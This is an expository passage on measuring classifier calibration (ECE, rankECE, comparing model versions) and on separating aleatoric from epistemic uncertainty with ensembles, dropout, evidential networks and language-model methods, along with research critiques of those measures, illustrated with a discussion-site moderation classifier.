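V-ECE gave the most accurate values of these four, but ordinary ECE ranked the classifiers better. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all classifiers leaves their order unchanged. For the squared error, V-ECE is significantly better than debiased ECE according to the main text, but the difference is not significant in the appendix. V-ECE has a clearer advantage with more than two classes, where it recovered a median of about 70% of the absolute error, while an existing kernel-based estimator was too high in 98% of tests.

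The measure that Chatterjee and Barber propose, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a recalibration method. Sort the cases by prediction, so that z₁ is the lowest prediction and y₁ its outcome, and compute

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − z_i)(y_{i+1} − z_{i+1}).

If the classifier is calibrated, the errors of two neighbours are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If both predictions are too high by 0.1, the product averages 0.01, the squared calibration error. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total up-and-down movement of the miscalibration across all predictions. For the classifier with 25 cycles, V is at most 20 and the true squared error is 0.04, so with 10,000 cases the shortfall is at most 0.0021.

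In simulations with smooth and rapidly varying miscalibration, rankECE came closer to the true calibration error than binned estimates did. It also did better on four sentiment classifiers for Amazon reviews, in samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, although the reference value there was itself an estimate, a debiased ECE from 50,000 reviews. Noise remains even when bias is removed. For 1,000 cases with predictions near 0.8, the large-sample test that Chatterjee and Barber derive rejects perfect calibration only if rankECE exceeds about 0.008, which corresponds to a root-mean-square calibration error of 9 percentage points.

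### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose the site measures an ECE of 3.1% before an update and 4.6% after it. Each test uses 1,000 new posts in 15 equally full bins, with an accuracy of about 80% in each bin. In such a test, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of 3.9% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so both readings are consistent with perfect calibration. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of 1.08 points, so two perfectly calibrated versions would differ by 1.5 points or more about one time in six. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the site has no good evidence of a rise. It can't rule one out either, because a small true calibration error barely changes the measured ECE at this sample size.

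The site can reduce the noise by running both versions on the same posts with the same verdicts. One simpler measure is average confidence minus overall accuracy. If each version is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 posts, chance in the verdicts gives the change in this measure a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If both versions classify the same 1,000 posts and differ on only 60, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 points, because the verdicts on the other 940 affect both versions equally. This measure misses errors that cancel between confidence levels, but it has no noise floor, so it is useful alongside ECE.

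The bins should also be the same for both versions. If the site uses equal-mass bins, it can set the edges once from the pooled confidences of both versions. Even then, the noise floors may differ. Suppose an update lowers a classifier's confidence from 95% to 80% and its accuracy falls to match. Both versions are perfectly calibrated, yet with 1,000 posts and 15 equally full bins, the expected ECE nearly doubles, from 2.1% to 3.9%. When the overestimates differ like this, ranking the versions by ordinary ECE can put them in the wrong order.

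The site uses a simulation to estimate the ECE each version would have if it were perfectly calibrated. It keeps the version's confidences, replaces each actual result with a random one that is correct with probability equal to the confidence, and computes ECE. The average over 1,000 repetitions is the noise floor. Only about 5% of perfectly calibrated versions would score above the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs.

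To get a 95% interval for the difference in ECE between the two versions, the site can draw 1,000 posts with replacement from the test set, keeping each post's verdict together with both versions' predictions. It computes the difference on that sample, repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. If posts in the same thread tend to get similar verdicts, it should draw whole threads instead of single posts. Resampling adds noise, which raises both ECEs and does not always cancel in the difference. The interval is therefore only approximate when the true errors are small or the noise floors differ, and the site should check the result with debiased ECE. This resampling doesn't work for rankECE, because copies of the same post become neighbours and the formula then squares that post's error.

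Each task needs enough cases of its own. If the site tests ten forums with 200 posts each and uses 15 bins, the noise floor is 8.7% for every forum. Averaging the ten ECEs makes the result more stable but leaves the floor at 8.7%. Pooling all 2,000 posts lowers it to 2.8%, but errors on different forums can then cancel. Using five bins per forum instead lowers the floor only to 5.0%. To reach a floor of 1% at 80% accuracy, a forum would need about 15,000 posts with 15 bins or 5,000 with five. A site that checks 20 forums after each update, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should also expect about one false alarm per update.

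## How aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are computed

ECE does not show where a classifier's uncertainty comes from. To find out, the standard methods run several models on the same post and compare their probabilities. They attribute the uncertainty to the data if every model gives a probability near 0.5, and attribute much of it to ignorance if the models give confident but contradictory answers.

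### Entropy, mutual information and variance

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a list of probabilities p₁ to p_K:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

Entropy is measured in bits. With two classes, it is 1 bit when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.47 bits when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one class is certain.

The mutual information between two unknown quantities is the average amount by which learning one of them lowers the entropy of the other. Here the two unknowns are the label of a post and the parameters of the model. The parameters count as unknown because many different settings fit the training data about equally well. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution that describes how plausible each setting is, given the data. Averaging over the posterior gives

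H(average prediction) = average H(individual prediction) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions measures the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average after learning the right parameters. The mutual information measures the epistemic part, the uncertainty that learning them would remove on average. Averaging over the full posterior of a large network is infeasible, so in practice a handful of models represents it, and the mutual information is the total minus the average entropy.

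The same split works with variances. Code the verdicts as 1 and 0, as for the Brier score. If model i gives acceptance a probability of p_i, and the average over the models is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

The terms again stand for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With more than two classes, this formula applies to one class at a time, whereas entropy covers all classes at once.

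### Two models, one stated probability

Suppose the discussion site trains two classifiers and publishes the average of their probabilities. For a sarcastic post, both give 0.5. For a post in unfamiliar slang, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1.

| Post | Two predictions | Average | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
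| Slang | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 = 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |

ECE depends only on the average and the verdict, so it can't distinguish these cases. If readers accept half of the posts of each kind, the average is perfectly calibrated for both, even though each classifier alone is overconfident by 0.4 on the slang posts.

Calibration can also change while the split stays the same. If readers accept 90% of the slang posts and the site treats a tie as "acceptable", its confidence on these posts is 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.9, a gap of 0.4. The split is still 0.47 and 0.53 bits, because neither formula uses the readers' verdicts.

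Entropy and variance do not always rank posts in the same order. Predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.0025, and so do predictions of 0.88 and 0.98. The mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.031 for the second. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the reason. For two classes and a large training set, the mutual information (in units of 1.44 bits) is approximately

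variance of the prediction / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability. The denominator is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so the same disagreement counts for more when the true outcome is nearly certain. The variance in the numerator shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, which fits the idea that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. The derivation assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities and that the data can identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

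Other measures compare the models in pairs. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k/q_k), over all ordered pairs of predictions p and q, including each prediction with itself. For the slang post, it gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1.27 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is bounded, gives 0.27 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. An epistemic value can therefore be interpreted only if the measure is named. Pairwise measures also take longer to compute for large ensembles, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

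For a numerical prediction, each model outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. If two models predict that a post will draw 10 and 14 complaints, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric uncertainty is 9 and the epistemic uncertainty is 4.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design and training data. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. For a new post, the site runs all M networks, averages their probabilities and applies either formula. Training, storage and prediction all take M times the resources needed for one network. Five networks are common, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. They rate deep ensembles as the standard for judging other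 methods, because networks with different seeds tend to reach distinct solutions whose predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters need fewer resources but can lose this advantage. In one such design, BatchEnsemble, the members made nearly identical predictions.

A trained model might have come out differently if it had used another random seed or if the site had collected other verdicts. Jain and Bates measured both effects with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data.

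1. Give every training example a random weight, and make several reweighted copies of the data in this way.
2. Train a deep ensemble on each copy.
3. Compute the mutual information over all the networks together.
4. Divide it into a part that comes from the seeds, within each copy, and a part that comes from the differences between copies.

They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data. With ensembles of ten, the whole procedure takes 110 networks per dataset. On ImageNet, they had the resources to train only ensembles of four. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across the test examples.

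| Dataset | Part from reweighting ÷ part from seeds | Ordinary ensemble ÷ part from seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (news articles, 4 classes) | 0.42 | 0.88 |

An ordinary ensemble thus captures most of the variation due to seeds but leaves out the variation due to the data. Together, the slopes imply that it captures roughly 55% to 80% of the full bootstrap estimate. Its estimates rank examples well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.96 with the variation due to seeds. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would, but their experiments used only one size of each dataset, so they don't test this directly.

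### Dropout and variational networks

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which helps prevent overfitting. Normally all the units are active after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at prediction time, so S runs on the same post give S different predictions, which are used in place of an ensemble's predictions. This requires training only one network but running it S times for each prediction. The dropout rate controls both how strongly training resists overfitting and how much the predictions vary, so the site can't tune one without affecting the other.

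A variational network learns a distribution for each parameter, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width. Learning both doubles the number of values to learn and, Gillis and Trappenberg estimate, the computation needed for training. Training brings the combined distribution as close to the posterior as that simple shape allows. For each prediction, the site draws S sets of parameters from this distribution and runs the network with each.

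In both methods, the sampled networks stay close to a single solution, so they tend to agree on unfamiliar inputs where separately trained networks would disagree. This makes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty too low.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs, in a single run, evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The evidence sets the parameters α_k = e_k + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the α_k.

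Two measures describe the evidence. Vacuity measures how little there is of it, and dissonance measures how much it conflicts:

vacuity = K/S

dissonance = Σ_k b_k × [Σ_{j≠k} b_j × (1 − |b_j − b_k|/(b_j + b_k)) / Σ_{j≠k} b_j].

Here b_k = e_k/S is the belief in class k, and terms with a zero denominator count as zero. With two classes, dissonance is twice the smaller belief.

| Evidence for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" | Probability of "acceptable" | Vacuity | Dissonance |
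|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 16 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0 |

Vacuity corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, and dissonance corresponds roughly to aleatoric uncertainty. The first two rows have the same stated probability, so ECE can't distinguish them either.

An evidential network takes about as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one, but the training labels don't specify how much evidence it should output. That amount depends on a penalty in the training loss, and Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this penalty among the method's main weaknesses. The basic version can also output strong evidence for inputs far from its training data. Prior networks address this by training on unfamiliar inputs, which works only if those resemble the ones the network later receives. Posterior networks instead estimate how common similar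 inputs were in the training data.

### Estimates for language models

Training several large language models just to estimate uncertainty is usually too expensive, and dropout at prediction time makes sense only for models trained with it. Methods for large language models therefore vary the question, compare existing models, or measure how sensitive one model is to changes in its parameters.

Clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues published in 2024, varies the question.

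1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For a question about when the series *The Office* ended, one might specify the American version and another the British.
2. The model under test answers the question several times under each clarification.
3. The evaluator computes the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and the average entropy of the answers within one clarification.
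4. The difference between the two is the aleatoric part, and the average within a clarification is the epistemic part.

The difference is the mutual information between answer and clarification. In an ensemble, mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, but here it measures aleatoric uncertainty because the disagreement comes from the question. If half the clarifications specify each version and the model always answers 2013 for one and 2003 for the other, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all aleatoric. If the model instead splits its answers for each version evenly between two years, and the versions have no year in common, the total is 2 bits, 1 aleatoric and 1 epistemic.

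Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that answers are a poor guide to ambiguity. If a model has learned only the American date, it may give that date for both versions, and the estimate then misses the ambiguity. Two clarifications with the same meaning can also lead to different answers, and the estimate then includes ambiguity that isn't there. They instead use a language model to group the clarifications by meaning and, optionally, to estimate how plausible each meaning is. The aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy over the groups.

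They tested the methods on ambiguous and clear questions about facts, images and databases, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.2 90B and, except on images, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one; guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the version with plausibilities reached 0.633 and clarification ensembling 0.609. The two scored almost the same on factual questions, but the version with plausibilities scored about five points higher on database questions, where many different queries can correctly express the same meaning. It also used far fewer output tokens, with 157 instead of 645 per factual question and 196 instead of 5,073 per database question.

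Nahum and colleagues also kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On the factual questions, using smaller models lowered the AUROC of the answer-based methods by up to 4.2 points, even though the questions' ambiguity had not changed. An answer-based estimate therefore partly measures what the model knows. However, the alternative does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, and an AUROC of 0.633 is still low for deciding when to ask a user for clarification.

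Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. They score the similarity in meaning of two answers, up to a maximum of 1, and compute

aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

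epistemic = total − aleatoric.

"Aleatoric" here means inconsistency among a model's own answers, which can also come from guessing. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.7. Epistemic uncertainty is negative when a model's answers resemble those of other models more than they resemble one another.

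Hamidieh and colleagues mainly tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. A larger language model graded the answers. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. On every task, averaged over the models, total uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones better than the aleatoric part alone. AUROC, which measures this separation, rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

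The epistemic part works best as a supplement to the aleatoric part. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Used alone, it can be worse than the aleatoric part at identifying wrong answers. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, Hamidieh and colleagues withheld the models' most uncertain answers and averaged the error rate over all levels of withholding. The average was 0.254 with the aleatoric part, 0.343 with the epistemic part and 0.208 with the total. Disagreement between models is also less informative for tasks such as summarisation, where models can give different but equally good answers, and it misses errors that all the models share.

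Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, need only one model. They ask how much its probability p for an answer would change if its parameters were slightly different. The gradient g lists the rate of change of p with respect to each parameter. For small changes, the variance of p is approximately

gᵀ Σ g,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, which describes how uncertain each one is and how they vary together. This matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, and estimating it would require training data that developers rarely release. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all parameters are independent and equally uncertain. The epistemic part is then proportional to the squared length of g, and they use p(1 − p) as the aleatoric part. For an answer of several tokens,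 they average the token probabilities first. One run forwards through the model and one backwards to compute the gradient are enough.

On small classification problems, where the posterior could be sampled, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and the sampled value ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The estimates were then tested on whether they could separate right from wrong answers by four language models. One baseline was P(True), in which the model is asked whether its own answer is correct.

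| AUROC | TriviaQA (quiz questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On quiz questions, the epistemic estimate performed close to chance. A model can be wrong about a fact without being sensitive to small changes in its parameters. The gradient method ran 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that sample several answers. However, its results varied so much between models that Grünefeld and colleagues advise against relying on it for individual answers.

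The method ranks answers but does not truly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The size of the parameter uncertainty is unknown, so the ratio of the two parts has no meaning. The method's aleatoric estimate also equals what the variance formula counts as total uncertainty. For the slang post, where the average is 0.5, the estimate would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. Estimates from different models are not comparable either. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on the estimates from three models, it did no better than guessing on a fourth. The same problem could arise between two versions of one model, since an update changes the parameters.

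### One calibrated score from both parts

The site still needs a rule for acting on the two estimates. The usual rule is to refuse to classify a post if its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and otherwise to use the classifier's probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this rule makes refusal completely certain just above the threshold and ignores epistemic uncertainty just below it. It may also lead to refusing a post that would have been easy to classify. They replace the rule with an extra class, "don't know", whose probability can take any value from 0 to 1. They define epistemic uncertainty as how unusual an input is, measured for example by its distance from the nearest known examples, so their method does not need an ensemble.

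1. Correct the classifier's raw scores with temperature scaling.
2. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of every example in a held-out set, and find the value that 5% of them exceed.
3. Change the label of those 5% to "don't know".
4. Fit a function that converts epistemic uncertainty into a raw score for the new class, choosing the function with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the relabelled set.
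5. For a new input, apply softmax to the old scores and the new one together.

Suppose a post has scores of 1.4 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". If its epistemic uncertainty converts to a score of −3, the probabilities are 0.79 for "acceptable", 0.20 for "unacceptable" and 0.01 for "don't know". If it converts to a score of 1, they are 0.52, 0.13 and 0.35. Confidence in "acceptable" falls as epistemic uncertainty rises, so an ECE computed over all three classes reflects that uncertainty.

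Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared this method with the threshold rule using an ImageNet classifier, four measures of epistemic uncertainty and ten sets of images. They had used one of the sets for fitting. They counted "don't know" as the correct answer for objects outside the known classes. In 38 of the 40 comparisons, ECE fell or stayed the same to one decimal place. It fell most on photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, from 22.6% to 17.3%. In the other two comparisons, on corrupted photographs and artistic renderings of known objects, ECE rose by 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The error rate rose in 12 comparisons, by at most one percentage point.

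The method helps most with unfamiliar objects and helps little with familiar ones in poor images. Even with the best calibrated of the four measures, ECE on the corrupted photographs was almost 48%. The probability of "don't know" also depends on the choice of 5%, because the method learns that class from the most unusual held-out examples, whether or not the classifier gets them right. On the discussion site, a post in rare slang could count as "don't know" even if the classifier judged it correctly.

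## Whether the computed split measures what it claims to

The formulas for the split always return two numbers, but neither number necessarily measures ignorance or noise. Critics have challenged mutual information as a measure, the definitions behind it, the idea that more data removes epistemic uncertainty, and the estimates that networks produce in practice.

### Mutual information and ignorance

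An ensemble's predictions for a post represent a belief about one unknown number, the share of readers who would accept the post. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that measures of uncertainty should have. With two classes, these properties amount to the following.

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
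- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief settles on a single share.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible.
- Spreading the belief out around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty or, in a weaker version, does not lower them.
- Moving the belief towards 50% without changing its shape raises aleatoric and total uncertainty or, in a weaker version, does not lower them.
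- Moving the belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

The table applies the entropy and variance formulas to four beliefs. All the shares listed in a row are equally plausible.

| Share of readers who accept the post | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
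| Either 0% or 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Anything from 30% to 70% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Anything from 60% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

In the first row, the site has no information about the post, yet the entropy formula assigns most of the uncertainty to the data. The second row could describe a post with a code word that is either harmless or a slur. The site has more information about this post, because it has ruled out every share in between, yet mutual information is at its maximum. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. Mutual information also differs between the last two rows, although the beliefs are equally wide.

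The aleatoric estimate has a related fault, because ignorance affects it too. In the first row, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is only the average over everything the site considers possible. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available examples. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the data stayed the same.

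*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposes computing the variance for each label and adding up the results. The separate values show which label is in doubt, which is useful when some mistakes are more serious than others. Variance correctly gives the last two rows the same value, but it still gives the code word a higher value than complete ignorance. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that variance-based measures that weight all labels equally have every property on the list except the one about complete ignorance.

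That exception is unavoidable for any measure that always rises when a belief spreads out. Replacing each share in the first row with a gamble that has the same average, so that 70% becomes 100% with probability 0.7 and 0% with probability 0.3, spreads the belief out and produces the second row, which must then get the higher value. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the property of always rising with spread is controversial.

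*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) defends mutual information as a measure of how much a prediction's uncertainty could fall with more data. The code word example fits this reading, since one reader's verdict would settle the matter. If every share is equally plausible, one verdict reveals much less. The objection therefore counts strongly against treating mutual information as an amount of ignorance, but only weakly against using it to choose which post to ask about.

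### Definitions that contradict each other

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same two-point belief to show that researchers mean different things by "epistemic". If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum for the code word, because one model gives acceptance a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. If it is the number of models that still fit the data, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. Other researchers define it by an input's distance from the training data, which the belief alone does not determine.

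"Aleatoric" is ambiguous as well. Suppose acceptance rises and then falls with the length of a post, and the site fits a straight line. More data will never make the line fit. Some researchers count the remaining error as aleatoric because no straight line can avoid it, while others do not because a curve would remove it. Many frameworks define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part, so this choice changes both numbers. In a conversation, the classification can also change from one turn to the next. A question's ambiguity is irreducible if a language model must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask the user what they mean.

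In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to distinguish, including the uncertainty of a prediction, the effect of more data on it, the model's accuracy and the variation in the data. They therefore think conflicting definitions are a problem even when each paper states its own. They start instead from the decision that someone has to make.

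1. Specify the loss from each possible action under each possible outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss according to the model's probabilities.
3. Use this expected loss as the measure of uncertainty.
4. Specify a source of further data. The reducible part is the uncertainty that unlimited data from this source would remove, and the rest is irreducible.

If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty equals the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, it equals the entropy. Other losses give other measures. Suppose the site loses 5 points for publishing an unacceptable post and 1 point for removing an acceptable one. If a post is unacceptable with probability 0.1, publishing it is better, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.5, removing it is better, also with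 an expected loss of 0.5. The two posts are equally uncertain for this decision, although their entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit.

On this account, mutual information only estimates the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. The account makes the question precise, but the site would still have to specify where future data will come from and predict how its classifier will respond to them.

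### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the standard measure. The proof uses a small artificial example, which translates to the discussion site as follows.

All verdicts so far come from a news forum, where they are as random as fair coin tosses. The site is about to open a comedy forum, whose readers will either accept every post or reject every post, with equal probability. The task is to predict the first verdict there.

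1. Verdicts in the news forum follow the same distribution whichever kind of readers the comedy forum will have. However many of them the site collects, its uncertainty about the comedy forum stays at 1 bit.
2. Anyone who knew which kind of readers the comedy forum has could predict the verdict with certainty. The aleatoric part is therefore 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit.
3. A single verdict from the comedy forum reveals the kind of readers and removes the whole bit.

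All of this uncertainty is epistemic under the measure, but it doesn't fit the definition of epistemic uncertainty because more data of the kind the site trains on never reduces it. It would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. Since no division into two classes can satisfy both the measure and the definition, Young uses three: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

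The contradiction is exact only if the training data contain nothing from the comedy forum, but a small overlap does little to reduce the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each verdict there goes against the forum's general attitude with probability 0.1, and one in 10,000 training verdicts comes from that forum. Young's bounds imply that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 training verdicts. Ten verdicts collected in the comedy forum would leave less than 2% of it.

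Defenders of the definition can remove the contradiction by taking "reducible" to mean reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts this, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. Researchers also commonly rely on the narrower meaning, for example when they validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. Young does not claim to be the first to notice that the source of uncertainty and its reducibility are separate, and the theorem does not show how often classifying uncertainty by one rather than the other would give a different result in real data.

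A high epistemic estimate does not show whether the site needs more verdicts or different ones. In this example, sending the uncertain post itself to a reader avoids the problem, because the verdict then comes from the right forum. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because a prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated over many such forums.

### Tests on image classifiers

If the aleatoric and epistemic parts measure different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (NeurIPS 2024). They reimplemented 19 methods, 12 of which produce a distribution of predictions that the entropy formula can split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo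 dropout. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for 11 of them.

Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also under-represented in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that two separate methods gave estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary network's own uncertainty, and the other was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

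The Mahalanobis method was the best at telling corrupted images from normal ones, and its estimates were unrelated to disagreement among human annotators. Combining separate methods may therefore work better than splitting the output of one. However, the Mahalanobis method had an advantage because it was trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones.

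The benchmark covers only classification, and its main results come from networks trained to convergence on a large dataset. Epistemic uncertainty may be easier to separate when training data are scarce. Even so, the results are strong evidence against treating the two outputs of the entropy formula as independent measurements.

### Larger models and larger ensembles

Disagreement between models can also disappear without any new information about the inputs, as Kirsch shows with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all networks trained on the site's data give the slang post from the earlier example a probability of 0.9, and the other half give it 0.1. If each member is a single network, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, as before. It falls to 0.27 bits if each member is the average of two randomly chosen networks, and to about 0.04 bits if each is the average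 of twelve. The networks still disagree, but averaging them makes the members' predictions more similar.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided into groups of different sizes, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, mutual information shrank as the groups grew, and it became slightly worse at distinguishing those photographs from familiar images. The lost part can in principle be recovered, because the mutual information over all 24 networks equals the part between groups plus the part within them.

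Kirsch suspects that large networks average over many internal components in a similar way. He trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. When he widened their layers, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. He then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, and together they largely reproduced the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. This supports his explanation, though he allows that other mechanisms might be responsible. Extraction gave mixed results on larger pretrained image models.

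Young reports a more severe collapse in the comedy-forum example, again with a 0.1 probability that a verdict goes against the forum's attitude. The best available prediction is 0.5, and eight small networks converged on it as training continued. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. Young finds a different error in linear models with more parameters than training examples. Doubling the scale of the random initial parameters can quadruple the variance between the models, even though the data are the same.

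If an update replaces the site's classifiers with larger ones, a fall in estimated epistemic uncertainty is therefore not evidence that the new classifiers have learned more. For explicit ensembles, Kirsch's work suggests fixing this by computing mutual information over the individual networks before averaging them into groups.

### Questions with several correct answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions: which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and which medication is suitable for type 2 diabetes. The first has one answer, insulin, while the second has several that are not equally likely to be the right choice. Asking the user to clarify would not remove this ambiguity, whereas it could resolve an underspecified question.

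Aleatoric uncertainty can be defined as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. If only one answer is correct, epistemic uncertainty equals the negative log-likelihood the model assigns to that answer. A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot give a high probability to the correct one, so high entropy in its predictions guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model is accurate on average and often confident, low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty. This explains why entropy works well as a measure of epistemic uncertainty on the usual benchmarks, where each question has one answer.

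The guarantee fails when a question can have several correct answers. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers is exactly right if both are equally likely, and wrong by 1 bit if only one is ever correct. Its output is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this output can distinguish them. An ensemble does not solve this. If each model is certain of a different answer and all those answers are equally likely, mutual information is at its maximum even though the average prediction is exactly right.

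Tomov and colleagues tested this on two new sets of ambiguous questions. They estimated the true answer distributions from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For example, for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They compared uncertainty estimates based on variation among answers, on ensembles and on the models' internal states. On these questions, performance dropped to nearly that of random guessing.

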